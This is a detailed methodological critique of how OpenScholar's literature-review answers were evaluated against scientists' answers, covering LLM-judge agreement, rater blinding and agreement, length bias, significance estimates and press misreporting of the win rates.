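| Quality | OS-GPT4o: same score | OS-GPT4o: correlation | OS-8B: same score | OS-8B: correlation |
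|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | 49% | 0.21 | 47% | 0.34 |
| Coverage | 52% | 0.10 | 48% | 0.15 |
| Relevance | 36% | −0.01 | 53% | −0.20 |

Asai and colleagues call the correlation for organisation and coverage weak, but they read the results fairly favourably. They point out that most disagreements were between neighbouring scores, such as 4 and 5, and that Prometheus rarely gave a good score to an answer that people rated bad, or the reverse. In the main text they write that Prometheus's evaluations "often align with human rankings".

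Raters gave these answers about 4 on average, so a large share of the scores must have been 4s and 5s. Two people who each chose 4 or 5 by tossing a coin would agree half the time and never differ by more than one point. Agreement of around 50% therefore doesn't show that Prometheus can tell a better answer from a worse one, and the correlations suggest that it mostly can't. For the relevance of OS-8B's answers, it tended, if anything, to give higher scores where people gave lower ones.

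Prometheus's low correlation with the human raters may understate how well it judges. When nearly all scores fall in a narrow range, even a good judge will show a low correlation, because the scores vary so little. Human raters may not agree closely with each other on these scales either. For each version of OpenScholar, Prometheus's average score was within about 0.2 points of the raters' average on every quality, though an average over a hundred answers can be reasonable even when the judge scores single answers poorly.

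The team relies on this when it says that the ranking of the models stays the same. The ranking does hold for coverage, but not for organisation once GPT-4o alone is included. The raters scored GPT-4o alone higher than OS-GPT4o on organisation (4.63 to 4.47), while Prometheus scored it much lower (4.06 to 4.63). On relevance, the raters preferred GPT-4o alone by 0.2 points, while Prometheus scored the two almost equally. In both cases, Prometheus's error favours OpenScholar over the model it was meant to improve on. The error is also larger than the 0.11 points that separate OS-8B from GPT-4o alone in Prometheus's overall average, so that gap is very weak evidence of a difference in quality.

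LLM judges seem to do better on narrower decisions. Singh and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo decide whether a passage was relevant to a question, and it agreed with people 80% of the time. Rating a page of physics for coverage is much harder, and the human scores remain the better evidence for that task.

### The benchmark's successor

Asai and colleagues were right to warn about background material. Singh and colleagues soon noticed that more than 30% of the ScholarQA-CS lists required background that the question might not call for. They changed Scholar QA to start every answer with an introduction or background section, then reported its scores on the same 100 questions. The change may have made the answers better for newcomers to a topic, and 85% of the 2,433 user ratings were positive. But some of the system's lead over OS-GPT4o probably comes from its developers knowing what the lists would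 require.

*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) includes the successor, ScholarQA-CS2, as one of its 11 tests of AI research assistants. The questions are still about computer science, and an LLM judge still marks long answers against lists of criteria. ScholarQA-CS2 has 100 questions for practice and another 100 for the final test, so developers no longer need to tune a system on the questions that decide its score.

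The new version also deals with the problem the OpenScholar team had with PaperQA2. When every system searches its own collection, a high score may reflect better papers rather than a better system. AstaBench provides a shared search tool, which for this test returns only papers from before May 2025, and it records what each answer costs. However, systems can still use their own search tools, and commercial ones generally do.

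In the October 2025 results, Ai2's own Asta Scholar QA and two commercial tools, Elicit and SciSpace Deep Review, each scored about 85% or higher on ScholarQA-CS2. These percentages aren't comparable with the scores in the fifties on the old test. Bragg and colleagues report that high marks for citations set these three systems apart. Most of the other commercial tools scored only a little lower, but they did no better than a simple agent that lets a language model alternate between reasoning and searching.

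That simple agent gained 13.4 points when GPT-5 replaced OpenAI's earlier o3 model. Asta Scholar QA, which like OpenScholar takes the model through a fixed series of steps, scored lower with GPT-5 than with older models. Bragg and colleagues suggest that GPT-5's developers may have tuned it for the simpler way of working, and that specialised pipelines could become less useful if the trend continues. All of these results are more than a year old and predate the current generation of models. Bragg and colleagues also list better LLM judging as future work.

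## How did the experts judge the paired answers?

Human raters compared the scientists' answers with the AI answers on a website that showed one pair at a time. They read a question from ScholarQA-Multi and two answers, one from a scientist and the other from one of the three AI systems. The answers appeared in random order, labelled only A and B. Asai and colleagues asked raters to score both answers from 1 to 5 on organisation, coverage, relevance and usefulness, and then to pick the better one or call a tie. Raters could also explain their choice.

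The preprint includes some of the results, such as those for the question about cooling levitated nanoparticles. The rater gave the scientist's answer 5 for organisation, 5 for relevance and 4 for coverage, and gave OS-GPT4o's answer 5, 4 and 5. The totals are equal, so the rater must have chosen the winner separately from the scores. The rater preferred OS-GPT4o's answer because it had more detail from more sources, but complained that some of the sources were badly chosen.

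The team adapted the website from an earlier project at Ai2 and the University of Washington, *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023), which used it to compare general-purpose chatbots. The OpenScholar version added the detailed scales and a list of references for each answer. Each reference could include the paper's title, a link and the relevant text, according to a copy of the code's documentation (Ecosyste.ms, *Human Evaluation Annotation Interface for OpenScholar*, 2024), so raters could check claims against their sources. The earlier project's instructions encouraged raters to use Google or other tools, but the OpenScholar guidelines do not.

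Raters spent an average of five minutes on each pair of answers, which left little time for checking. A pair contained about 800 words and 18 citations, averaged over the three AI systems. Reading 800 words takes more than three minutes at an ordinary pace, so raters had less than two minutes left to give eight scores and a verdict.

Reviewers had much more time in another comparison of AI and human work. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked experts in language technology to review research proposals written by people and by an AI system. The reviewers spent an average of 32 minutes on each proposal of roughly 1,000 words and had to give written reasons for their scores.

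### What did a 3, a 4 and a 5 mean?

The guidelines describe every score on every scale. The table summarises the top three, which matter most because the average scores were around 4.

| Scale | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Mostly clear structure, with some lapses in flow | Clear, logical structure throughout, with minimal repetition | Flawless structure, with no contradictions or unnecessary repetition |
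| Coverage | Several representative papers, but more papers or points could improve it significantly | A variety of representative papers, with only minor gaps | A diverse range of papers and viewpoints, plus important points the question didn't mention |
| Relevance | Centred on the question, but with frequent digressions or redundant information | A few minor digressions | Everything in the answer helps to address the question |
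| Usefulness | Two or three helpful papers new to the rater, who would still need to read them | A great summary, though the rater might check minor details in one or two papers | The rater can fully trust it, with no need to search further or check details |

The coverage scale combines the number and variety of papers with the amount of information about each point. Under its criteria, an answer should review the area comprehensively and not rely on one or two papers. OS-8B had an advantage on this scale because its answers averaged nearly 22 citations, compared with six for the scientists' answers.

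The relevance scale should discourage padding because it penalises minor information unrelated to the question, but a 5 also requires enough depth and coverage of the core information. A 4 for usefulness requires a great set of papers and a detailed overview. So three of the four scales, all except organisation, give some credit for quantity.

The scores for the question about synthetic data suggest that raters applied the scales loosely. The rater gave the scientist's answer 2 for coverage, saying it discussed only two or three papers, but it cites six. OS-8B's answer got 4 for coverage and 5 for organisation, even though it lists the MathGenie paper as both its third and its fifth item, and the guidelines rule out a 5 for organisation if an answer has unnecessary repetition. The printed version of OS-8B's answer is cut short, so the full answer may well have covered more papers than the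 scientist's, but a more careful reading would probably have brought the two answers' scores closer together.

Usefulness is harder to interpret because the guidelines describe it from the point of view of someone doing their own literature review. A score of 3, for example, depends on finding papers "that I wasn't aware of". The raters hadn't asked the questions, so they had to imagine what the person asking needed. One rater slightly preferred an OS-8B answer on search models because the question seemed to come from a novice, but noted that the scientist's answer covered more recent work. Another rater could reasonably have preferred the scientist's answer, since the question asked for the latest work.

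A 5 for usefulness also shows only that the rater felt confident in the answer. Its wording implies that the answer needs no further checking, but a rater can't know that after spending five minutes on two answers. The published results combine 4s and 5s into a single "useful" category, so we can't tell how often raters felt able to trust an answer fully.

Raters saw the answers side by side, which seems to have affected the scores. The preprint gives each AI system's average score and how far it was above or below that of the human answers, so we can calculate the human answers' average in each comparison.

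| AI system in the comparison | Human organisation | Human coverage | Human relevance | Human answers rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 4.2 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 84% |
| OS-8B | 4.1 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 63% |
| OS-GPT4o | 3.7 | 3.5 | 4.3 | 58% |

Raters judged the same 108 human answers much less useful when they were paired with OS-GPT4o's answers than when they were paired with answers from GPT-4o alone. Different raters may account for part of the 26-percentage-point gap, but probably not all of it. The most likely explanation is that a one-page answer with six citations seems less thorough beside a two-page answer with ten. The scores are therefore best read as comparisons within a pair. Raters might have found a different share of OpenScholar's answers useful if they had seen those answers on their own.

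### Who were the raters?

All twelve experts who wrote answers were also raters, and four more people joined only to rate, for a total of 16 raters. No one rated answers to a question they had answered themselves. A diagram in Asai and colleagues' own copy of the preprint could suggest that the writers and raters were entirely different people, because it shows one group of experts writing an answer and a second group judging it.

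The team made sure nobody rated answers to their own questions. Presumably this also kept people from rating answers they had written, though the preprint doesn't state this. Some overlap between writers and raters is common when experts are hard to find. Of the 79 reviewers in the study by Si and colleagues, 24 (30%) had also written proposals, compared with 75% for OpenScholar. Si and colleagues also avoided giving reviewers proposals from their own institution, a precaution the OpenScholar preprint doesn't mention.

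Most raters had also written answers, so they knew how much a person can do in an hour. This may have made them kinder to the human answers, which would have lowered OpenScholar's win rates. But the choice of questions suggests that some of the writers were close to the project. If so, some of the raters were too, and they may have hoped the AI would do well. The published figures are not enough to measure either effect.

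At the start of its section on the expert evaluation, the preprint lists doctoral students, research scientists and university professors among the participants, but its limitations section describes the 16 raters as doctoral students and postdocs. The second description is probably more accurate, because all twelve writers were doctoral students or postdocs. At most four of the raters can have been more senior, so describing the panel as professors would be misleading.

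The sixteen raters covered three fields, with about five people per field, and each field includes several specialities. Asai and colleagues tried to match raters to topics, but acknowledge that raters may have missed finer differences on questions outside their immediate area. Each rater also had a lot of influence because the panel was small. If the work was evenly divided, each provided about 6% of the judgements, and a much larger share of those in their own speciality.

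### How far did the raters agree?

One to three raters judged each pair, depending on who was available. Asai and colleagues report agreement between raters of 0.68 when a tie counts as a separate verdict and 0.70 when ties are merged. They don't name the statistic, and the meaning of these figures depends heavily on which one they used.

The simplest possibility is raw agreement, which would mean that two raters of the same pair gave the same verdict 68% of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Averaged over the three systems, raters preferred the AI answer about 51% of the time, preferred the human answer 38% of the time, and called a tie 11% of the time. Two people choosing at random in those proportions would agree 42% of the time (0.51² + 0.38² + 0.11²).

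Another common statistic, Cohen's kappa, corrects for luck:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. If 0.68 is raw agreement, the raters disagreed in about one case in three. Kappa is then (0.68 − 0.42) ÷ (1 − 0.42) = 0.45, where 0.42 is the agreement expected by chance, and researchers usually call that moderate. If 0.68 is already kappa, the raters agreed in 0.42 + 0.68 × 0.58 = 81% of cases and disagreed in about one in five.

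The preprint's wording sounds more like raw agreement, so the lower estimate is the safer assumption. The software includes a script that calculates agreement, but the documentation that Ecosyste.ms copied doesn't name the measure either. It is also unclear how the team merged ties. They may have counted a tie as agreeing with either side, or combined ties with one of the other verdicts. Merging ties raised the figure by only 0.02, so most of the disagreement probably wasn't about whether to call a close contest a tie.

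The number of pairs behind the figure is also missing. With 108 questions and three AI systems, there were 324 pairs, and the team collected "more than 400" evaluations. If each evaluation covers one pair and the total was only slightly above 400, fewer than 100 evaluations were second or third opinions, and around three quarters of the pairs had a single rater. A raw agreement of 68% on about 75 pairs has a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points.

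Most of the verdicts are therefore one person's opinion, and a colleague might well have disagreed. This matters less for the overall win rates than for any single question, since random disagreements largely cancel out over a hundred questions. But a preference shared by most raters, such as one for longer answers, could still skew the win rates. It would also make raters agree more often, so high agreement doesn't rule it out.

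Si and colleagues reported agreement in a way that is easier to interpret. They split the reviewers of each proposal into two halves, used one half's scores to pick out the top and bottom quarters of the proposals, and checked how often the other half's scores gave the same result. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement on the same measure was 66.0% and 71.9% at two AI conferences, so agreement on the proposals was low. The 56.1% isn't comparable with OpenScholar's 0.68 because the tasks and measures differ.

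### Could raters tell which answer was human?

The team removed the names but kept every answer's original wording and length, so the text could still reveal who wrote it. OS-GPT4o's answers were on average nearly two and a half times as long as the scientists', and OS-8B's were twice as long. A rater who assumed the longer answer came from the AI would have been right most of the time.

Raters could also find clues to who wrote each answer in its style. In the printed examples, OS-GPT4o puts the name of each technique in bold, calls methods "innovative" or "promising", and ends an answer on the blood–brain barrier with a paragraph beginning "In conclusion". OS-8B answers the request for papers on synthetic data with a numbered list of titles. The scientists write more plainly and sometimes make mistakes in English. Most raters had recently written several answers of this kind, so they probably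 knew well what a human one looked like.

A rater who looked at the references could have quickly recognised the answers from GPT-4o alone. Most of the papers it cited don't exist, so the website can't have had working links or source text for them. Length would have been less of a clue, because its answers were about as long as the scientists'.

The team reports no test of the blinding, so we don't know whether raters guessed which answers were written by people. A simple test would have been to ask raters, after each verdict, which answer they thought a person had written. Correct guesses about half the time would have shown that the blinding worked. Even if raters usually guessed correctly, it isn't clear whether this helped OpenScholar or the scientists. Some scientists distrust AI text and would mark it down, while others may have been impressed that a machine could write it.

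Si and colleagues did more to hide the source. People and the AI system filled in the same template, with headings such as motivation and experiment plan. A language model then rewrote every proposal in the same style, and the lead author checked that the human proposals kept all their content. In a small test, expert judges who tried to tell the AI proposals from the human ones were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The template also kept the lengths closer together, at an average of 902 words for people and 1,186 for the AI.

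The OpenScholar team knew about this method and chose not to use it, which is defensible. Si and colleagues wanted to judge the ideas in the proposals, so the writing was a distraction. But readers of an answer to a scientific question need clear writing, and organisation was one of the qualities being rated. A language model that rewrote the scientists' answers would have corrected their English and might have restructured them, so raters would no longer have been judging what the scientists wrote.

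Raters saw the answers in their original text, so the ratings show which answer scientists would rather receive, which is useful for judging a tool. The ratings are less informative about which answer has better content, because raters may have been responding to the length, the formatting or a guess about the author. Rating a sample of the pairs again in a uniform style would have helped to separate these effects. The team did test shortened versions of OS-GPT4o's answers, but left the scientists' answers in their original style. On *LitReview Arena*, a more recent platform where experts compare anonymous literature reviews, raters judge the evidence as a separate quality, which none of OpenScholar's four scales measured on its own.

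## Which answers did the experts prefer, and by how much?

Raters preferred OS-GPT4o's answer to the scientist's three times as often as the reverse. OS-8B also won more comparisons than it lost, while GPT-4o without OpenScholar lost more than it won. The table gives the preprint's results. The figures in brackets show how far the AI answers scored above or below the human answers in the same comparison.

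| | GPT-4o alone | OS-8B | OS-GPT4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater preferred the AI answer | 31.9% | 50.8% | 70.0% |
| Tie | 13.8% | 12.3% | 6.8% |
| Rater preferred the human answer | 54.2% | 36.9% | 23.2% |
| Organisation (1 to 5) | 4.63 (+0.4) | 3.82 (−0.3) | 4.47 (+0.8) |
| Coverage (1 to 5) | 4.06 (−0.2) | 4.30 (+0.7) | 4.38 (+0.9) |
| Relevance (1 to 5) | 4.50 (−0.1) | 4.00 (−0.4) | 4.30 (0.0) |
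| Answers rated useful | 69.7% (−13.9) | 72.1% (+8.7) | 80.0% (+22.5) |

Raters preferred OS-8B's answer to the scientists' in 51% of comparisons, preferred the scientists' answer in 37%, and called the rest ties. Excluding ties, OS-8B won 58% of its comparisons, OS-GPT4o won 75% and GPT-4o alone won 37%. These shares compare the systems more fairly, because raters called a tie twice as often for GPT-4o alone as for OS-GPT4o.

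Raters never saw two AI answers side by side, so OS-GPT4o's higher win rate shows only that it did better than OS-8B against the scientists' answers. It would probably also win a direct comparison with OS-8B, but a rater who prefers OS-GPT4o's answer to a short human one because it has more detail might still prefer OS-8B's answer because it cites more papers.

### Why did OS-8B win with lower scores on two qualities?

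OS-8B's answers were less well organised than the scientists' and strayed further from the question, but they covered more. These three differences add up to zero (−0.3 + 0.7 − 0.4). If raters had added up their scores and picked the answer with the higher total, OS-8B should have won about as often as it lost.

The ratings and the preferences disagree even more clearly for GPT-4o alone. Its differences on the three scales add up to +0.1, slightly in its favour, yet it lost 54% of its comparisons and won only 32%. Either the raters gave some qualities much more weight than others, or they responded to something the three scales don't measure. In GPT-4o's case, that may have been its references, since most of the papers it cited don't exist.

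Asai and colleagues attribute OpenScholar's success mainly to coverage. The scores partly support this, because both winning systems beat the scientists on coverage and the losing system didn't, a pattern not found in the other two qualities. But coverage can't explain why OS-GPT4o did so much better than OS-8B. Their leads over the scientists in coverage were almost the same (0.9 and 0.7 points), while OS-GPT4o's wins exceeded its losses by 47 percentage points and OS-8B's by only 14. The two systems differed most in organisation, where OS-GPT4o scored 0.8 points above the scientists and OS-8B scored 0.3 below.

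It is plausible that broad coverage was enough to put an answer ahead, and that good organisation made the win more certain. But with only three systems, several other explanations would fit the averages equally well. Individual ratings would be far more informative, because readers could check whether the answer with the higher coverage score usually won.

Asai and colleagues also looked at a random sample of 59 explanations that raters wrote for their choices. Of these, 29% mentioned coverage as a key factor, 23% relevance, 12% organisation and 9% citations. The team concludes that coverage plays a crucial role, but coverage was ahead of relevance by only three or four explanations. The four shares add up to 73%, so at least a quarter of the explanations mentioned none of these factors.

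The percentages also don't show which answer each comment favoured. Some comments about relevance are complaints, such as one about an answer that spent half its length on a different question. One comment listed under coverage prefers the answer with "smaller coverage" because it described the techniques in more detail. (The coverage scale rewards both breadth and depth, so this comment does belong there.)

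The preprint's introduction describes OpenScholar's answers as better than the experts' "particularly in terms of coverage and organization". That is true of OS-GPT4o but not of OS-8B, whose organisation score was the lowest of the three systems and below the scientists'. The team acknowledges in its results section that OS-8B's answers were less organised and less fluent than OS-GPT4o's.

The table gives mixed evidence on whether the pipeline improved the organisation of GPT-4o's answers. The average organisation score fell from 4.63 for GPT-4o alone to 4.47 for OS-GPT4o, but the lead over the scientists doubled from 0.4 to 0.8 points. The lead grew because the scientists' score was also lower in the comparison with OS-GPT4o.

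### The human answers had no fixed score

Raters' scores for the human answers depended on which system's answers they were compared with. Raters found 83.6% of the human answers useful when they compared them with answers from GPT-4o alone, 63.4% when they compared them with OS-8B's, and 57.5% when they compared them with OS-GPT4o's.

Chance is unlikely to explain why the human answers did so much better against GPT-4o alone than against either version of OpenScholar. Each comparison had about 100 judgements, and the 26-point gap between the human answers' highest and lowest shares is more than four times its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. The six-point gap between their shares against OS-8B and OS-GPT4o is smaller than its standard error, so it may well be due to chance.

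The experts' opinion of an answer probably depended heavily on the answer it was compared with, since a short answer seems less thorough beside a longer one. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, an Ai2 study of how to test AI research tools, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) describe human decisions as fundamentally comparative. This is one of their reasons for asking people to rank answers rather than score each one alone.

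However, a direct contrast on each quality doesn't fit all the scores. The human answers got their highest organisation score, 4.2, beside GPT-4o alone, even though its answers were the best organised and should have made theirs look worst organised. Beside OS-GPT4o, they scored 3.7. All four human scores were highest beside GPT-4o alone, which the scientists usually beat, and lowest beside OS-GPT4o, which usually beat them.

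This pattern looks more like a halo effect, in which an overall impression influences the scores for separate qualities. Raters who had decided the scientist's answer was weaker may have marked it down for organisation and relevance as well as coverage. If so, the quality scores partly result from the preference and can't fully explain it.

Different raters may also have contributed, because some people give 4s more readily than others. But a strict rater would normally be strict with both answers in a pair. If the raters of the OS-GPT4o pairs were unusually strict, they would have lowered OS-GPT4o's scores too, yet 80% of its answers counted as useful, the highest share for any system. So differences in strictness could have shifted the human scores, but they would not easily explain why the gap between human and AI answers changed direction.

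The comparisons may also have covered different questions. The team ran all three systems on the 108 questions but doesn't confirm in the preprint that raters judged every resulting pair. If they judged only some, the scientists' better answers might have appeared more often in one comparison than in another. This could explain some of the drop even if raters judged each answer the same way throughout.

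Whatever the cause, the human share changed from one comparison to the next, so the experiment has no fixed human level for an AI system to reach or exceed. OS-GPT4o's 80% is well above the human share in its own comparison but below the 83.6% that human answers got against GPT-4o alone. The three human shares average 68%, and all three AI systems score above that, including GPT-4o, which invented references.

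The same problem affects comparisons between the AI systems. Asai and colleagues write that raters found GPT-4o alone much less useful than the scientists or the other two systems. But GPT-4o's share of useful answers was only 2.4 percentage points below OS-8B's. The gap is large only when each system is compared with the human answers, where the difference was 13.9 points against GPT-4o alone and 8.7 points in favour of OS-8B.

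The score differences are safer to use than the scores themselves, because the same raters gave both scores in a pair and their strictness mostly cancels out. The differences may still exaggerate the gap if seeing one answer lowers the score of the other. The team could have measured this effect by asking some raters to score human answers without seeing OpenScholar's. The win rates avoid part of the problem, since raters can pick a winner without a consistent idea of what a score of 4 means.

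### Could the leads be due to chance?

The preprint gives no margins of error for the win rates and no significance tests. A sign test can provide a rough check. It ignores the ties and asks how surprising the split between wins and losses would be if raters had no real preference, so that each verdict was like the toss of a fair coin:

p = 2 × P(X ≥ k)

Here, n is the number of verdicts excluding ties, k is the number of wins for the side that won more often, and X is the number of heads in n tosses. The factor of 2 allows for an equally lopsided result in the other direction. A small p means chance alone would rarely produce such a split, and researchers conventionally treat values below 0.05 as significant.

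The test needs the number of judgements, which the preprint doesn't give for each comparison. If there was one judgement for each of the 108 questions, OS-8B's shares correspond to about 55 wins, 13 ties and 40 losses. A fair coin tossed 95 times would give a split at least as uneven as 55 to 40 about 15% of the time. The table shows the results for this and two other possible totals.

| Assumed judgements per comparison | GPT-4o alone (scientists ahead) | OS-8B (AI ahead) | OS-GPT4o (AI ahead) |
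|---|---|---|---|
| About 70 | 0.06 | 0.29 | below 0.001 |
| 108 | 0.01 | 0.15 | below 0.001 |
| 130 | 0.01 | 0.11 | below 0.001 |

OS-GPT4o's lead over the scientists is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, while OS-8B's could be. The scientists' lead over GPT-4o alone is probably real, though borderline if there were only about 70 judgements. The team would have needed about 190 independent judgements comparing OS-8B with the scientists for OS-8B's lead to reach the 0.05 threshold with the same shares.

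With 108 judgements, the data are compatible with OS-8B winning anywhere from about 48% to 67% of the verdicts that weren't ties. (For OS-GPT4o, the range is about 66% to 83%.) OS-8B could be slightly behind the scientists or well ahead of them, so "at least roughly level" describes its result better than "outperforms". The results make it unlikely that raters would prefer the scientists' answers by a wide margin, which is impressive for a model of this size.

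We can also use the verdicts to compare the AI systems indirectly. Leaving out ties, OS-8B won 58% of its comparisons with the scientists and GPT-4o alone won 37%. With 108 judgements each, that difference has a p-value of about 0.003, and the difference between OS-GPT4o and OS-8B has a p-value of about 0.01. With about 70 judgements each, the p-values rise to about 0.02 and 0.04. The evidence that OS-8B does better than GPT-4o alone is therefore stronger than the evidence that it does better than the scientists.

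### How many judgements were there?

If each of the team's "more than 400" evaluations covers a pair of answers, there were probably between 130 and 140 judgements per comparison. But raters also scored each answer separately, so an evaluation could mean one scored answer. In that case, 400 evaluations cover only 200 pairs, or about 70 per comparison, and both estimates are well below 190.

OS-8B's shares of wins (50.8%), ties (12.3%) and losses (36.9%) probably don't come from one verdict per question. There were 108 questions, and no split of 108 verdicts gives these three percentages after rounding. Among totals up to 150, only 65, 122 and 130 do. A total of 65 would mean 33 wins, 8 ties and 24 losses, and a total of 130 would mean twice as many of each.

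The other two systems' percentages don't exactly match any total up to 150 judgements, possibly because of small rounding errors in the preprint. OS-GPT4o's usefulness figures would fit 80 or 120 judgements, but not 65 or 130. The team may have collected different numbers of judgements for each system, or averaged each question's ratings before calculating the percentages, so the percentages can't establish the totals. If OS-8B's total was 65, however, raters judged its answers to at most 65 of the 108 questions.

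All the p-values above also assume that the judgements are independent, and many aren't. Suppose one scientist wrote a poor answer and three raters compared it with OS-8B's. All three would probably prefer OS-8B's, but their verdicts would be evidence about only one human answer. Counting them as three separate wins makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

A common formula gives the approximate number of independent judgements that m related ones are worth:

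m ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

In this formula, r is the correlation between the judgements, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. For two raters of the same pair, the kappa of 0.45 estimated earlier is a reasonable value for r, which makes their two verdicts worth about 1.4 independent ones. The kappa estimate assumed that the preprint's agreement figure of 0.68 was raw agreement. That assumption is more likely to be right because Hwang and colleagues, several of whom also worked on OpenScholar, list the figure as 68% in a table where they label another benchmark's figure as Cohen's kappa.

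If 130 judgements consisted of 108 first opinions and 22 second opinions, they would be equivalent to about 116 independent ones, a small loss. Repeated judgements by the same person could matter more, because 16 raters made all the judgements and some may have generally preferred long answers or plain ones. With 108 judgements, each rater would have made about seven. Even a weak correlation of 0.1 between one person's judgements would make the 108 equivalent to fewer than 70 independent ones.

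The first row of the table is therefore a sensible cautious estimate, even if the team collected many more than 70 judgements per comparison, and OS-GPT4o still has a clear lead there. Twelve people wrote all the human answers, and having several answers from the same writer would weaken the evidence further.

The individual ratings would replace most of these assumptions, but the team appears not to have published them. Ai2 says OpenScholar's data is publicly available but doesn't specify whether that includes the ratings. The preprint's link for the expert evaluation leads to the code for the rating website. According to a November 2024 copy of the documentation on Ecosyste.ms, this release includes a sample file of answers and a script for calculating the results. The website saves ratings in a database that the team can export as a spreadsheet, so releasing them without the raters' names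 should take little work. Other researchers could then count the judgements and check whether a few raters or writers had a large effect on the result.

### How the press reported the result

Times Higher Education mistakenly credited the 70% to ScholarQABench, the set of test questions, instead of to OS-GPT4o, which uses OpenAI's model to write its answers. Readers therefore could not tell from the article that the better result depended on a commercial model.

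The same article praised "cheap research round-ups" in its subheading and put the cost at less than a penny in its opening sentence. That price is for OS-8B, the cheapest system, whose lead over the scientists may be due to chance. OS-GPT4o, which had the highest win rate and a clear lead, cost about five cents per answer, which is still very little.

Other accounts merged the two results into a range. Nature Asia's press release described OpenScholar's answers as more helpful than the experts' "around 50% to 70% of the time". *PhD Students, Pack Your Bags* (Bordoloi, 2026), an article on the technology site Sify, gave the figure as 51% to 70%. A range suggests one system whose performance varied or was hard to measure. No system in the experiment won about 60% of the time, though a reader might reasonably assume from the range that the free model did.

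The press release's word "helpful" could also cause confusion, because raters scored usefulness separately from overall preference. They rated 72% of OS-8B's answers and 80% of OS-GPT4o's answers as useful. The range of 50% to 70% refers to overall preference.

Bordoloi also exaggerated the work the system had replaced, describing it as years of research and weeks or months of writing. The scientists in the experiment spent an average of about an hour on each answer.

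The University of Washington attributed all three percentages correctly and explained that the 70% came from combining OpenScholar's pipeline with the much larger GPT-4o. A shorter notice on the university's AI website gave only the 51%, the correct figure for OS-8B, the model the team trained itself. Neither the university nor Times Higher Education mentioned ties, so readers would probably have assumed that the scientists won the other 49% of comparisons with OS-8B, when they won 37%.

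## Did OpenScholar win because its answers were longer?

Both versions of OpenScholar won more comparisons than they lost, and their answers were much longer than the scientists'. GPT-4o without OpenScholar wrote answers about as long as the scientists' and lost more often than it won. The table gives the preprint's averages, with words per citation in the last column.

| Who wrote the answer | Words | Length relative to the scientists' | Citations | Words per citation |
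|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 289.5 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 48 |
| GPT-4o alone | 281.3 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 74 |
| OS-8B | 578.6 | 2.0 | 21.6 | 27 |
| OS-GPT4o | 716.3 | 2.5 | 9.8 | 73 |

The AI systems with longer answers had higher win rates, as we would expect if raters simply liked longer answers. Three systems are too few to prove that, and they also differ in their search and their language model.

The gap in length may be wider in the Nature version. Times Higher Education gave averages of 424 words for the scientists and 706 and 1,447 words for the two versions of OpenScholar, or 1.7 and 3.4 times the scientists' average, but didn't specify which version wrote more. A new way of counting words would probably have raised all the preprint's averages by a similar proportion. The new figures don't fit that, whichever version of OpenScholar wrote more, so some of the answers may have changed.

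### Do raters prefer longer answers?

Length bias is a preference for longer answers that goes beyond the value of the extra text. It is hard to measure because longer answers often contain more information, so a rater who usually picks them may be biased or may be judging correctly.

Language models that judge answers are known to favour longer ones. Asai and colleagues cite *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a way to remove bias from automatic judges. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) tested four LLM judges on pairs of answers to research questions and found that three favoured longer answers. Adding a sentence to the judges' instructions to counter the bias changed at most 3% of their decisions.

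The evidence on human raters is more mixed. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired experts in seven fields to compare answers from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, with popular answers from Reddit. The experts preferred GPT-3's answers 62% of the time overall, but only 24% of the time in history. History had the longest human answers, averaging 356 words, and they exceeded GPT-3's length by the widest margin. The experts may have preferred the human answers in history because they were longer, but history also had the most complex questions, so GPT-3 may have answered them worse.

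Xu and colleagues also studied the reasons people gave for their preferences. Completeness was decisive in 12 of 50 explanations from experts, but in only six of 50 from non-experts in an earlier study. The non-experts were more likely to value brevity. Experts may therefore favour longer answers more than other people do, and wanting a complete answer is a defensible reason.

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 20,000 votes from researchers, who compared pairs of AI answers based on the same papers. The coefficient for the effect of length, which is 0 if length makes no difference, was 0.14. It was 0.25 on Chatbot Arena, which compares general chatbots, and 0.33 on Search Arena, which compares AI systems that search the web.

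Hou and colleagues reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes and found that the effect of length disappeared when they allowed for each answer's citations and for how much of its content was missing from the other answer. An answer that was longer by one standard deviation (a typical difference between two answers) was about one percentage point less likely to win, which could easily be chance. An answer with more content of its own was about four points more likely to win. The researchers who voted seem to have valued extra information more than extra length.

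The result was very different for ResearchQA, a smaller dataset with 169 usable comparisons by doctoral-level annotators. There, a typical difference in length raised an answer's chance of winning by 21 percentage points. However, every comparison involved the same two models. If one of them usually wrote answers that were both longer and better, some of the apparent effect of length would be due to quality.

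So scientists don't always prefer longer answers, but in some settings they may strongly prefer them. The conditions of the OpenScholar experiment could have encouraged this preference. OpenScholar's answers were typically at least twice as long as the scientists', and raters spent about five minutes on each pair, compared with 15 to 30 minutes for the experts in Xu and colleagues' study. Working out which answer contains more takes time, so hurried raters could have relied on length, which they can see at a glance.

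### The team's test with shortened answers

To check for length bias, Asai and colleagues picked 50 questions at random and prompted GPT-4o to summarise OS-GPT4o's answers in under 300 words. The summaries averaged about 333 words, less than half the original length but 15% longer than the average human answer. Raters then compared the summaries with the scientists' answers in the same way as before.

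They preferred the shortened answer or called a tie in 75% of cases. For the full answers, wins and ties add up to 76.8%, so removing more than half the text made almost no difference. The sample was small, however. With about 50 verdicts, the true figure could be anywhere from about 62% to 85%, so the test can't rule out a moderate effect of length. (Since 75% of 50 is 37.5, the team must have rounded the figure or used a slightly different number of verdicts.)

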